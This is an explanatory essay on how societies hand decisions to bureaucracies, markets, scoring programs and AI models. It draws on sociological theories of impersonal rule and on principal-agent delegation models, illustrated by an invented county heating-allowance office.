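# How societies hand decisions to bureaucracies, markets and machines, and what this suggests about AI

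## What it means to hand decisions to a system

Delegation means giving another party, or a system, the authority to make a decision that one could have made oneself. Voters delegate to parliaments, parliaments to ministries, and patients to doctors. Modern societies also delegate to impersonal procedures, such as office rules, market prices, pension formulas, credit scores and now AI models. Danzig's *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022) groups these together because they all reduce the world to a few standard inputs (entries on a form, prices, bits) and work from the patterns in those inputs. Here, "technical system" means any formula, score, program or AI model that turns standard inputs into decisions. Bureaucracies and markets are older systems with which to compare it.

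The party that delegates a decision is the principal, and whoever or whatever makes the decision is the agent. Lawyers use "agent" more narrowly. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, holds that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as a go-between. The wider usage is useful for comparing clerks with software, although a scoring program cannot be sued.

### One office, four ways of deciding

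In an invented example, a county office pays a heating allowance to households "in need". One applicant is a roofer who earns 2,400 euros a month from April to October and about 100 euros a month in winter.

At first, a caseworker decides. The county council is the principal and the caseworker is its agent. She reads the file, asks the roofer about the winter and grants the allowance. A colleague might have refused it, and neither would have broken a rule. This freedom to choose among outcomes the rules allow is called discretion, and the caseworker has a lot of it.

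After complaints about unequal treatment, the director issues a rulebook under which the office pays applicants whose income averaged less than 1,500 euros over the past six months. The roofer applies in November. Her average from May to October is 2,400 euros, so the office turns her down. Her average over twelve months is about 1,440 euros, so she would have qualified under a twelve-month rule. The caseworker can see that the result is silly, but she can no longer use her own judgment. That discretion has moved to the people who chose six months over twelve, and they made that choice once for all applicants.

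A few years later the office buys a program that converts twenty entries on the application form into a score from 0 to 100 and recommends payment at 60 or above. This is an automated decision system, meaning software that makes or recommends decisions about people. Caseworkers may still reject a recommendation if they write down why.

A person can have the right to decide without controlling what is decided. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Real authority, in their account, depends on who holds the information, and overload and urgency are among the things that affect how much of it a subordinate has. They had human subordinates in mind, but the idea also applies when the subordinate is a program. A caseworker with fifty files to clear by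 evening keeps her formal authority but signs what the program recommends. Her override rate, the share of recommendations she rejects, falls close to zero, and no one can tell from that rate alone whether the program is usually right or she has stopped checking the files.

Finally, the office brings in an AI model. It reads the form, the attached letters and the bank statements, then drafts a decision with reasons, which goes out unless a caseworker objects. A letter from the roofer's employer about winter lay-offs can count again, as it did with the first caseworker. This restores something like discretion, but the model now exercises it, and neither the director nor the supplier can fully predict how it will handle unusual cases.

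The council could formally cancel any of these arrangements with one vote, but in practice what matters is revocability, or how easily the principal can actually take the authority back. With a rulebook, the council only has to issue a new edition. After ten years of using the AI model, however, the experienced caseworkers have retired, the form leaves out questions a human would want to ask, and the tax office has begun to use the model's output for its own purposes. The council can still legally take the authority back, but doing so would be very expensive.

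### Who accepts and who resists

Four groups meet in this office, and they want different things from it.

- The adopters are the council and the director, who choose the system and pay for it.
- The officials are the caseworkers, who work with it every day.
- The people it decides about are the applicants.
- The wider public consists of taxpayers, voters and newspaper readers, most of whom will never apply.

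Danzig makes a similar cut when he asks how much opacity is tolerable, and treats subjects, users, partners and overseers separately.

One group may welcome a change that another opposes. Applicants who suspected favouritism may be glad of the rulebook that the caseworkers resent. Caseworkers may come to like the score because it ends arguments at the desk, while a refused applicant wants someone to argue with. Interests also differ within each group. The rule that shuts out the roofer does not harm a cleaner on low, steady wages, who used to depend on the caseworker's mood.

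When a source reports resistance to an algorithm, it matters who resisted. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, note that judges, journalists and law enforcement officers have pushed back against algorithms in their own work, treating them as irrelevant, inefficient or a threat to their status. This is good evidence about professionals whose discretion is at stake, but defendants and newspaper readers might see the same software differently.

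### Where the question about machines came from

The idea of a machine that governs is almost as old as the computer. On 28 December 1948, *Le Monde* ran a review of *Cybernetics*, which had been published about two months earlier. In the book, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out a new science of control and communication in animals and machines. The reviewer was Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar whom Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique* describes as a philosopher trained in mathematical logic. Hardly any true computers existed at the time, and there were none in France (Triclot, 2010, *La machine à gouverner*).

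Dubarle's article, which Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints in full, starts with modest machines that sort bibliographies, run a postal-cheque centre or play chess. It then describes a *machine à gouverner* (governing machine), which would collect data on production and markets, allow for how people react on average, and work out the most likely course of events and the most favourable decision. A state that owned one would be the best-informed player in every game and could, without violence, leave everyone else to choose between ruin and cooperation with its plan.

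He did not expect it soon. People change their behaviour in response to results, which keeps changing the rules on which the calculation depends, and he cited the Gallup Poll's failure in that year's American presidential election as an example. He thought such a system could be stable only if the mass of players were ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit them, or had enough goodwill to leave their decisions to a privileged few. A delegation can therefore last because people do not notice it or because they agree to it, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which.

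Triclot reports that less than two years later, Dubarle was playing the idea down. He said the means for such a government had hardly begun to exist and there was time to think about it.

Wiener answered him in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, published in 1950 and revised in 1954. In the revised text he quotes the friar at length. The machines of his day were far too crude to take control of anybody, but he worried that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use them to tighten control over the rest, or that political leaders would govern by techniques as narrow as if a machine had designed them. He extended the warning to bureaus, armies and corporations, which he called "machines of flesh and blood", and he held that people who hand their decisions to either kind of machine remain responsible for what follows.

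Wiener also distinguished decision machines that learn from those that cannot. A machine that cannot learn does exactly what its owners asked for, however much they regret it, as the six-month rule did in the roofer's case. A machine that learns will not necessarily decide as its owners would have, or in a way they would accept, which is the director's problem with the AI model. Wiener advised examining the laws that govern a machine's actions before letting it decide anything about human conduct. This is much easier to do with a rulebook than with a system that learns.

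Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, raised a different objection. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's sentences back into questions, and he was startled by how quickly they confided in it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but argued that "they ought not be given such tasks" because even their correct decisions would rest "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in *The Limits of Computation*). Just Tech's short summary of the book explains that he distinguished deciding, a computation that someone can eventually program, from choosing, which takes judgment and so draws on emotions and other things outside mathematics.

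This argument still applies if machines improve. Weizenbaum (1976) wrote in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. But he argued that a computer gets its knowledge of the world differently from a human being, and so would stay alien to some human concerns however intelligent it became.

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist to whom Weizenbaum was replying, had complained that the book made extreme statements and later contradicted them, making it hard to find a definite viewpoint (McCarthy 1976). According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy saw no apolitical objection to psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too, and that patients treated by a computer would learn to regard themselves as objects.

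They disagree about whether a decision is good only because of its result or also because of who made it and on what grounds. Someone on Weizenbaum's side could therefore accept every accuracy figure for the office's program and still want a caseworker. *The Limits of Computation* records that he also had a more practical worry. He warned in 1972 that no human would any longer be responsible for "what the machine says", which would leave no basis for challenging it.

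### Two readings of the past

People who look back over earlier transfers of this kind tend to come away with one of two stories.

In one, people cling to control and distrust impersonal decision-makers. When an institution sorts people into categories, they are likely to dispute the definition, the boundary or their own place in it, and the institution often has to adjust. Farrell and Fourcade draw here on the political scientist James Scott, who found that even people with very little power manage to obstruct the institutions above them. Professionals defend their discretion, as the judges did. On this view, people in a quiet office may still be resisting in ways outsiders don't see, by working slowly and filling in forms creatively. By Weizenbaum's argument, the distrust may be reasonable, in which case there is no particular reason for it to fade.

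In the other story, people object at first, then adapt and eventually stop noticing. Danzig takes this view of bureaucracies and markets, which he says seemed artificial and alienating when they were new but stopped seeming so as people got used to them. Kevin Kelly, an editor at the magazine *Wired*, argued for the same view in 2008, using a passage by Weizenbaum that the writer Nicholas Carr had just quoted. *Eliza's World* (Carr, 2008), an essay marking Weizenbaum's death, quotes him on how a computer becomes so enmeshed in a structure that removing it would fatally damage the whole, so that introducing it may amount to "an irreversible commitment". Kelly replaced "computer" with "printing" in the passage. It still read as true, and he thought printing had left people better off.

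Kelly's substitution does show that irreversibility alone is no argument against a technology. It is weaker evidence that people accept the technology. If nobody can remove a system any more, people will live with it whatever they think of it, and so will seem content with it.

Another possibility fits neither story well. Farrell and Fourcade argue that people can contest a classification only if they know about it, and that machine-learning systems gather data and assign categories largely out of sight. Older bureaucracies often ignored complaints, but the public at least noticed their failures. If that is right, the past could mislead in either direction. For example, people may be quiet about an AI system that they would have fought had it been a paper form with boxes to tick.

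### Five signs, and who gets to see them

Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. "Resistance" and "acceptance" can each refer to at least five kinds of observation, and no kind of study measures all of them.

| Sign | In the benefits office | Where researchers see it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion | Residents tell a pollster that a person should decide | Surveys | What they would do with an allowance at stake |
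| Choice in an experiment | Volunteers, with money riding on accuracy, pick the caseworker's estimate or the program's | Laboratory and online experiments | Whether the choice holds outside, where applicants seldom get one |
| Routine use | Caseworkers follow 97 of 100 recommendations | Records of deployed systems, observation in offices | Whether they agree or lack the time to differ |
| Organised protest or litigation | A tenants' association sues over refusals | Case reports, court files, the press | What the refused applicants who never complained think |
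| Withdrawal of the system | The council cancels the contract | Case reports, official inquiries | Whether protest, cost or plain error brought it down |

All five could occur in the same county in the same year without anyone contradicting themselves. Most residents might tell a pollster they dislike the program, while caseworkers follow it nearly every time and a few dozen applicants challenge it in court. A researcher would conclude that people resist the program from the survey and court records, but that they have adapted to it from the usage records.

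The signs also come from different groups. Surveys mostly measure the views of the wider public, which has little to lose either way. Usage records in an office like this one describe officials. Adopters are the ones who withdraw a system, and they may do so because the contractor went bankrupt. Few case reports cover systems that nobody fought. An applicant who never learns that a program scored her will not protest or sue, and the usage records will list the denial of her application as one more recommendation that the caseworker followed.

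## Sociological theories of impersonal rule

Long before offices had computers, sociologists were asking why people put up with decisions from an impersonal office. Their answers lead to different expectations about who will object to such a system and how.

### Why people obey an office

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defines rule as the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. Habit, affection and self-interest all produce obedience, but Weber thought that even together they were an unreliable basis for rule. Rulers therefore also try to make people believe in their right to rule, which he calls legitimacy.

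People may grant that right to a chief because tradition gives him his position, or to a leader because they think him extraordinary (Weber's "charismatic" authority). Under legal authority, the modern form, they owe obedience to an impersonal order of rules, and they obey an official only because her command is lawful and within the powers of her office. A taxpayer owes the tax inspector no personal obedience, so the state can replace one inspector with another or, arguably, with a program.

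In his chapter on bureaucracy, reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, Weber describes a system in which rules fix each office's duties and powers. Higher offices supervise lower ones and hear appeals against them. Officials work full-time from written files, have specialist training, and follow general rules that anyone can learn. The rules also bind the agency, whose power to regulate a matter by decree does not allow it to issue a separate command for each case.

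He thought this kind of office had spread because it was technically better, much as machine production is better than hand production. It was faster, more precise and more predictable than unpaid local dignitaries or committees. It also treated everyone alike, "without regard for persons", which he noted is also the watchword of the market. This equal treatment appealed to people who had lived under privileges and favours. The historian Theodore Porter later gave a related explanation of why officials rely on numbers.

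But Weber also expected the same public to become angry with its offices from time to time. People who demand equality before the law want fixed rules, but when one person's case strikes them as unjust, they want an exception, which the office cannot make without breaking its own principle. He thought that people without property had most reason to be dissatisfied, since equal treatment does nothing to even out their chances in life. His theory predicts anger about particular cases that seldom becomes a rejection of impersonal rule. The neighbours who are indignant about the roofer's heating allowance would be just as indignant if the caseworker paid an allowance to her cousin as a favour.

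Weber thought people could obey a ruler without believing the rule was legitimate. They may feign loyalty, or submit because they are weak and have no acceptable alternative. His 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* adds "highly robust motives of fear and hope". If a ruler's staff share his interests and everyone else is helpless, he can even stop claiming legitimacy. In a benefits office, this would mean that the system's survival depends more on whether caseworkers believe in it than on whether applicants do.

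*Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, notes that critics have called Weber's model empirically inaccurate, and advises scholars to read it as part of a historical masterpiece and not as a guide to present-day administration. That is a good reason not to expect real offices to match Weber's list of features. His claims about obedience and permanence are separate, and may still be true of an office that fits the list poorly.

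### Why the authority is hard to take back

Weber called a fully bureaucratic system of rule "practically indestructible". Officials depend on their posts for a living, cannot stop the system alone, and share an interest in keeping it going. If the work stops, chaos follows, and the public cannot improvise a replacement. Habit also sustains the system. Some followers of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin hoped to abolish acquired rights by destroying the public records, but Weber thought this naive because people would go on following the rules they were used to even without the records.

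The office will also work for whoever controls it, which in the vocabulary of delegation means that the agent can stay in place when the principal changes. An occupying army need only replace the top officials to keep it running. Bismarck had spent years making his ministers dependent on him, and was surprised when they carried on unperturbed after he resigned.

Weber argued that being indispensable does not in itself give officials power, since slaves were indispensable to some economies and had none. But he thought that any political master, whether a monarch, a parliament or the people, is a dilettante compared with its trained officials, and that officials widen the gap in knowledge by keeping what they know secret. Aghion and Tirole later modelled a similar gap between formal and real authority.

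In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner describes "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. One of his examples is the computer-scored college entrance test. American pupils spent much of their last school year practising for it, and an official of the testing organisation reported teachers' warnings that schools would stop requiring writing if the test did not require it. Schools were starting to redefine education to fit the test they had adopted to measure it. In the benefits office, staff would similarly come to define "in need" as scoring 60 or above.

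Winner saw the same thing in organisations that had achieved their original aim. After the moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, missions to Mars and colonies in space, and he thought each proposal relied on the argument that the great team must not break up. He suggested that if a society depends on a system, and the system needs a new purpose to survive, the society will support that purpose whatever its value.

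Winner's term "technological drift", as The Society Pages explains it, means that people gradually commit themselves to networks of technology without realising how hard it will be to leave. In *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner calls the same condition somnambulism, or sleepwalking, in which people enter arrangements and learn the terms only afterwards. He rejects the idea that technology determines what societies do, because he thinks people make real choices without noticing.

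Others then have to live with those choices. Winner mentions a young man who liked long walks at night in San Diego, where everyone was expected to drive. The police repeatedly arrested him as suspicious, and it took a Supreme Court decision to vindicate him.

If this account is right, people should resist little when an institution adopts a system, which is when resisting would be easy. Their objections would come years later, as complaints about "side effects", when other things already depend on the system. The theory's weakness is that it can explain any silence, whether or not people are content.

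### Rules built into things

Weber's rules still need somebody to obey them, but in *Where are the missing masses, sociology of a few mundane artefacts* (1992), the French sociologist Bruno Latour considers rules that do not. He begins with a notice on a door in Paris one freezing February, which said that the automatic door-closer was on strike and asked people to keep the door closed. An institution that wants a door shut can ask everyone who passes through to close it, pay a porter, or install a closer. The closer does the porter's job, but people have to push the door hard enough to get through, which a small child or a frail person may not manage.

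In a later book, *Pandora's Hope* (1999), Latour gives the example of the speed bump. A road sign appeals to drivers' concern for other people, whereas a speed bump makes them slow down to protect their suspension. Drivers behave much the same way in both cases, but the bump works even if they don't think the rule is legitimate or know that there is one.

The sociologist A. Aneesh studied programmers in India who worked for American companies, and used the word "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, for the way code organised their work. *Global Labor* (2009) contrasts algocracy with bureaucracy. A clerk who has learned a rule can still break it, at some risk, but software can leave out the forbidden action. If a benefits form will not go to the next page until a field is filled in, the caseworker cannot leave it blank, however good her reason.

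People who cannot disobey such a rule can still get around it. Latour writes that his car irritated him so much by forcing him to wear a seat belt that he had his mechanics disconnect the sensor. The caseworker can similarly type a zero into the field and move on. If Latour and Aneesh are right, much resistance to technical systems will consist of small workarounds like these. But both writers are better at describing how a system constrains people than at predicting when people will fight it.

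### Where the discretion goes

Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, thought that the discretion of front-line officials was very hard to get rid of. Tighter rules mostly change where officials use it. His *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is about public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal with citizens directly and never have enough time or money to do everything the rules require. They have to choose which cases to check closely and how to interpret vague conditions. In his view, these choices and the routines officials invent to cope with the workload are the policy, whatever the legislature intended.

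Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argue that computers removed discretion that rulebooks had left to frontline officials. They traced two Dutch services, student grants and speeding fines, through three stages.

| Stage | What the computer does | Human part in individual cases | Key staff | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Stores data | Full | Case managers | Open, with ample discretion |
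| Screen-level | Assesses cases | Partial | Production managers | Detailed, with little discretion |
| System-level | Runs the whole process | None in routine cases | System designers | Detailed, with no discretion in carrying it out |

Grants officers once decided for themselves whether a student was gifted and poor enough. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts. They gave one girl less than they would have given a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for his own education.

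The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so the officers' room for judgment kept shrinking. By the early 1980s officers were formally responsible for each decision but in practice pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person looked at the application only if the student lodged an objection. From about 1996 the agency began to do without the clerks who typed in the forms. Applicants entered their own data, other agencies' computers supplied the rest, and the remaining staff maintained the systems or answered questions.

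Most of the change in how speeding was punished came at once, in 1990. Until then, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Afterwards, cameras recorded the offence and a central agency sent out a fixed fine. Proving that the sign was missing no longer helped, because the law did not allow a reduction. At first, the agency did not print its telephone number on the penalty notice.

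Bovens and Zouridis conclude that discretion moved to system designers, who decide what a vague term in the law will mean in code. For example, an administrative court rejected the way the designers of the grants system had turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm.

By the mid-1990s, students in the grants case were complaining in large numbers, and the clerks disliked what had become conveyor-belt work. Management responded to this resistance by redesigning the systems, and the redesign removed more of the clerks. Politicians had approved the laws and the budgets, but the change was never explicitly debated in public, which fits Winner's idea of sleepwalking rather well.

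The two authors limit their claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar legal cases, preferably under laws with an if-then structure. They do not extend it to teaching, nursing or policing. The trend continued in such agencies. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report in *Automated Discretion* that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. The tax decision also fixes a citizen's official income, which other agencies use for means-tested payments, so a mistake in it can affect those payments too.

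The same chapter includes evidence for Lipsky. Inspectors who had to work through enforcement software behaved strategically and kept some of their discretion. In two other Dutch cases, Jorna and Wagenaar (2007) found that front-line discretion had become hidden rather than moving elsewhere. Where the law is complicated, officials can still steer the result by choosing how to enter a case. This makes override rates an unreliable measure of discretion. A caseworker who adjusts the inputs until the program recommends what she wants will never need to reject a recommendation, so she will appear in the records to defer completely.

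Keeping a human at the screen may not make a system safer. Bovens and Zouridis cite a Dutch study from 2000 in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that, from a constitutional point of view, the screen-level office may be worse than both the street-level and the system-level office.

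### Decisions that nobody can follow

If an official has no say in a decision, a citizen with a grievance has nobody to take it to. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" for this reason. In *Rule by Nobody*, an essay in Real Life, Adam Clair quotes her prediction that violence will become more attractive as public life becomes more bureaucratic, because people have no one to argue with. Clair extends her point to algorithms, which feel no shame and cannot be persuaded. He also cites the anthropologist David Graeber's observation that people at the bottom of a hierarchy put a lot of effort into working out what those above them want, while those above can remain oblivious. People trying to work out how an algorithm ranks or scores them are in much the same position.

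John Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, took up Aneesh's term in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) and made the worry more precise. He assumes that a public decision is legitimate only if the people it binds can follow the reasoning and take part in it, however good the results. Algorithms increasingly make or shape public decisions by methods that citizens cannot follow, so he concludes that these decisions lose legitimacy, even if they are more accurate than those they replaced. This complaint differs from the one about secret data collection, and publishing all the data would not answer it.

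Danaher doubts that there is an easy solution. Governments could keep algorithms out of public decisions, but they would lose whatever the algorithms do better. They could add human reviewers, but the reviewers would not help much if they could not follow the algorithms' reasoning either.

Citizens never followed most official reasoning, and in Weber's account parliament was also a dilettante among experts. But a ministry's expert could at least explain a decision to another expert. Farrell and Fourcade note that even specialists are often mystified by the learning systems they have designed.

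Weber and Danaher also mean different things by legitimacy. Weber means a belief that people hold. They may believe a decision is legal if the right body passed the rules, even without understanding the reasoning. Danaher means a standard that a decision can fail whether or not anyone minds. Both could therefore be right about the same program. The public might accept it because parliament approved it, even though it falls short of what a government owes its citizens.

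### Who can find others with the same complaint

James Scott spent much of his career studying people who avoided the state because they had no hope of winning an argument with it. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how governments make a population "legible", for example by giving people fixed surnames or straightening streets. It also describes a French tax on doors and windows, which officials could count from outside without measuring the house. Peasants responded by building houses with fewer openings. His earlier *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), based on fieldwork in a Malaysian village, collects other methods, such as pretending to comply. People can use these methods without an organisation, but they need to know what the state is counting, as the French peasants did.

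Farrell and Fourcade think machine learning takes this knowledge away. They describe it as a combination of two older institutions, bureaucracy and the market, a comparison that Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi later applied to large AI models. An algorithm puts people into categories, as a bureaucracy does, and adjusts as they react, as a market does. A bureaucracy's categories are broad and named, but a learning system can sort people into thousands of narrow, unnamed groups that change with their behaviour. Netflix, for instance, has more than two thousand "microcommunities" of viewers.

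Their main example is American credit. Until the 1970s, lenders commonly refused whole neighbourhoods, mostly poor and Black ones, a practice called redlining. Anyone could see the refused areas on a map, and the residents of each area shared a grievance against the same banks. Lenders later replaced the map with a credit score for each person. Some later systems use signals as weak as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. If a lender turns down two people because of their battery levels, they share a grievance but have no way of knowing it.

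The economic historian Karl Polanyi expected societies to push back against markets that harmed them. Farrell and Fourcade expect the pushback against algorithms to be weaker, or at least more scattered. The internet makes it easier to mobilise people, but they think this kind of mobilisation is more emotional and less stable.

The argument is most convincing for systems that keep learning and use many weak signals. It does not fit the Dutch speeding fine, which applies one published rule to every driver. A fixed program may even make organising easier than it was under caseworkers, because a wrong formula gives thousands of people the same complaint in the same month, whereas an unfair caseworker's refusals differ from case to case.

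People can also adapt to an algorithm without understanding it. Clair points out that website owners have reshaped their pages to suit Google's secret ranking algorithm. But website owners have a financial incentive and can try many changes and watch the results, whereas someone who applies for a heating allowance once a year cannot experiment like that.

### Which predictions could be tested

Some of these claims can't be tested. Counting protests could not distinguish Winner's sleepwalkers from contented people, and Danaher's main claim is about what governments ought to do. But several other claims concern things researchers can observe, and the theories disagree on some points.

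Lipsky and the Dutch authors disagree about whether caseworkers still have discretion when a program is involved in the decision. Suppose a program recommends payment at a score of 60 or higher. If caseworkers still shape the outcome through what they type in, far more applicants should score just above 60 than just below it, and the difference should be larger for some caseworkers than for others. If there is no such difference, discretion has probably moved elsewhere.

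Weber and Winner both imply that a system's age and its connections to other systems protect it from withdrawal better than good performance does. A researcher could test this by comparing systems with similar error records and seeing which ones governments withdraw. It would count against the theory if governments dropped old, well-connected systems as readily as new ones. A researcher could also look for reverse adaptation by comparing the aims in an agency's founding documents with those in its reports ten years later, to see whether they have shrunk to what the agency's software measures.

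Belief in legality is harder to separate from the lack of an alternative, but an experiment could do it. An agency could offer a free, simple human review to a random half of the applicants it refuses and make sure they understand the offer. If most of them accept, their earlier silence came at least partly from helplessness. Researchers could test Weber's expectation about flare-ups more easily by showing some people one sympathetic victim of an error and others only the statistics.

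Testing Farrell and Fourcade's prediction requires a change in what people know. If a law forces lenders to tell rejected applicants which signals counted against them, joint complaints and lawsuits should increase even if the rejection rate stays the same. If complaints and lawsuits do not increase, something other than ignorance, perhaps the cost of a lawyer, was stopping applicants from acting together.

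## Political science models of when to delegate

While sociologists have mostly studied people who live under impersonal rule, political scientists and economists have more often asked why anyone with the power to decide would give it away. They have identified four main motives for delegating. A short mathematical model shows when an agent's expertise is worth the risk that the agent wants something different from the person delegating.

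### Four reasons to give a decision away

A principal may delegate because the agent knows more. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, gives the example of trade agreements, which cannot specify the right tariff for every market condition and so leave national governments some room to respond, even though governments are tempted to set tariffs too high.

Delegating also saves effort. The political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran compare the US Congress to a company that can make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. According to their grant abstract on Grantome, they see delegation as a response to Congress's own inefficient policy making. Even well-informed legislators may hand over a decision because committees and floor votes are slow.

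Some principals delegate to keep themselves from breaking a promise. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government that always does what seems best at the time can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. For example, a regulator might promise an electricity company a fair price if it builds a power station. Once the station is built, the regulator can please voters by cutting the price. A company that expects this will not build, so the regulator would do better if somebody else set the price. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff applied this reasoning to inflation and showed that the public can gain from a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. People later used his argument to support independent central banks.

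Legislators may also delegate to avoid blame, as the political scientist Morris Fiorina argued in 1982. If a law leaves the painful details to an agency, voters may get angry at the agency while the legislators take credit for the law's aims. Kent Weaver later found this motive in governments that linked benefits to prices, and experiments have tested how much blame people avoid by delegating.

These motives affect how easy it should be to reverse the delegation. A council that wants expertise should be able to take the decision back if the expert turns out to be wrong. A government that wants to bind itself must make this difficult, because people won't believe a promise it can easily cancel. Politicians who want to avoid blame need the public to think they don't control the decision, even if they do.

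### The standard model, worked through

The economist Bengt Holmström introduced the model that much of this literature builds on. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) describes its simplest version, which also fits the heating allowance.

Let t be the right amount to pay a household, in thousands of euros, and suppose it is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. If the office pays x, the council's loss is (x − t)², so overpaying is as bad as underpaying by the same amount, and doubling the error quadruples the loss. The caseworker has read the file and knows t, but she is more generous than the council and would like to pay t + b, where b is her bias. The council knows b but not t.

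If the council keeps the decision, it has to pay everyone the same amount, and the best amount is the average, 0.5. Its expected loss is the average of (0.5 − t)² for t from 0 to 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

If the caseworker can pay whatever she likes, she overpays every household by b, so the loss is b². This is less than the flat payment's loss of 1/12 as long as b is below 1/√12, or about 0.289. With b = 0.2 the loss is 0.040, so the council is better off with a caseworker who overpays every household by €200 than with a flat payment of €500, which is often wrong by more.

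The council can do better still by setting a cap, c. The caseworker then pays t + b when this is below the cap and c otherwise. Households whose right amount lies between c − b and 1 receive c. The best cap equals the average right amount for these households, which is the midpoint of their range. So c = (c − b + 1)/2, which gives c = 1 − b. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano proved in 1991 that this is the best way to restrict the caseworker in this model if b is no more than 0.5.

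With b = 0.2, the cap is 0.8, or €800. The right amount is below 0.6 for 60% of households, and the caseworker overpays each of them by 0.2, which adds 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to the loss. The other 40%, whose right amounts run from 0.6 to 1, all get 0.8. Integrating (0.8 − t)² over that range adds about 0.005, for a total loss of about 0.029. In general, the loss is b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3, which simplifies to b² − 4b³/3.

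The council could also keep the decision and ask the caseworker for advice. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such advice will be vague, because the caseworker has a reason to exaggerate and the council corrects for her generosity. With b = 0.2, the most she can credibly report is whether t is above or below 0.1, and the council then pays 0.55 if it is above or 0.05 if it is below. When t is exactly 0.1, she would like to pay 0.3, which is halfway between the two payments, so she gains nothing by lying when t is on either side of 0.1. The expected loss is about 0.061.

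| Expected loss to the council | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone €500 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Ask for advice, then decide | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Let the caseworker decide | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| Let her decide up to a cap of 1 − b | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 | 0.083 |

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein compared asking an agent for advice with delegating the decision, and found that a principal prefers to delegate unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. At a bias of b = 0.3, unlimited delegation no longer benefits the principal, but delegation with a cap still does. As the bias grows, the cap falls until the caseworker has no discretion left. Political scientists call this pattern, in which a principal gives more discretion to an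 agent who wants similar things, the Ally Principle.

A simple cap is best here partly because every amount is equally likely. In Jia's example, where a cap is not best, the right amount is either 0.4 or 0.9 and the caseworker's bias is 0.1. If the council allows only those two payments, she picks the right one every time, because when she would like to pay 0.5, the nearer option is 0.4. Under the best cap, 0.9, she would pay 0.5 to people who should get 0.4. Anesi and Seidmann find that gaps between the permitted payments are useful when there are only a few possible cases. They compare these gaps to court instructions that stop jurors from settling on a lesser charge as a compromise. Fixed payment bands in a rulebook may restrain generous officials as well as save time.

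### Signing what one cannot check

In Holmström's model, the council decides in advance how much freedom to give its agent. Aghion and Tirole study a principal who keeps the right to decide but has to find out what the options are. She and her agent both investigate a set of possible projects, some very bad for one or the other. If she learns enough, she picks her favourite. If she doesn't, she approves whatever the agent proposes, provided their interests overlap enough, because she fears choosing a bad project herself.

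Suppose a director learns enough to decide in 20% of cases and her deputy does in 80%, independently of each other. She makes her own choice in that 20%. In another 64% (0.8 × 0.8), only the deputy is informed, and she signs his proposal. In the remaining 16%, neither is informed and nothing happens. The deputy therefore has real authority in nearly two thirds of cases, even though the director has all the formal authority.

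She could investigate harder, but a deputy who expects her to overrule him will put in less effort. Suppose her preferred option is worth 1 to her and his is worth 0.7 on average. With the figures above, she can expect 0.2 + 0.64 × 0.7, or about 0.65. If she becomes informed in half of all cases but he becomes informed in only 30%, she can expect 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.61, before counting her extra work. Aghion and Tirole conclude that giving the agent formal authority can be worthwhile because it encourages initiative. In their model, delegation also makes more sense for decisions that matter a lot to the agent and little to the principal.

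Being overruled does not discourage software, so the argument about initiative does not apply to a scoring program, although it might apply to the company that maintains it. The argument about signing does apply. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that people who approve a machine's output have meaningful control only if they have the time, information, incentives and attention to contest it. In a model by Deimen and Szalay, the better-informed party gets its way regardless of who holds formal authority.

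A caseworker who can reject a program's recommendation has a veto. Dessein found that keeping a veto as a safeguard typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest with the agent is extreme. A poorly informed principal may turn down good proposals, and an agent who expects this will propose what the principal is likely to accept.

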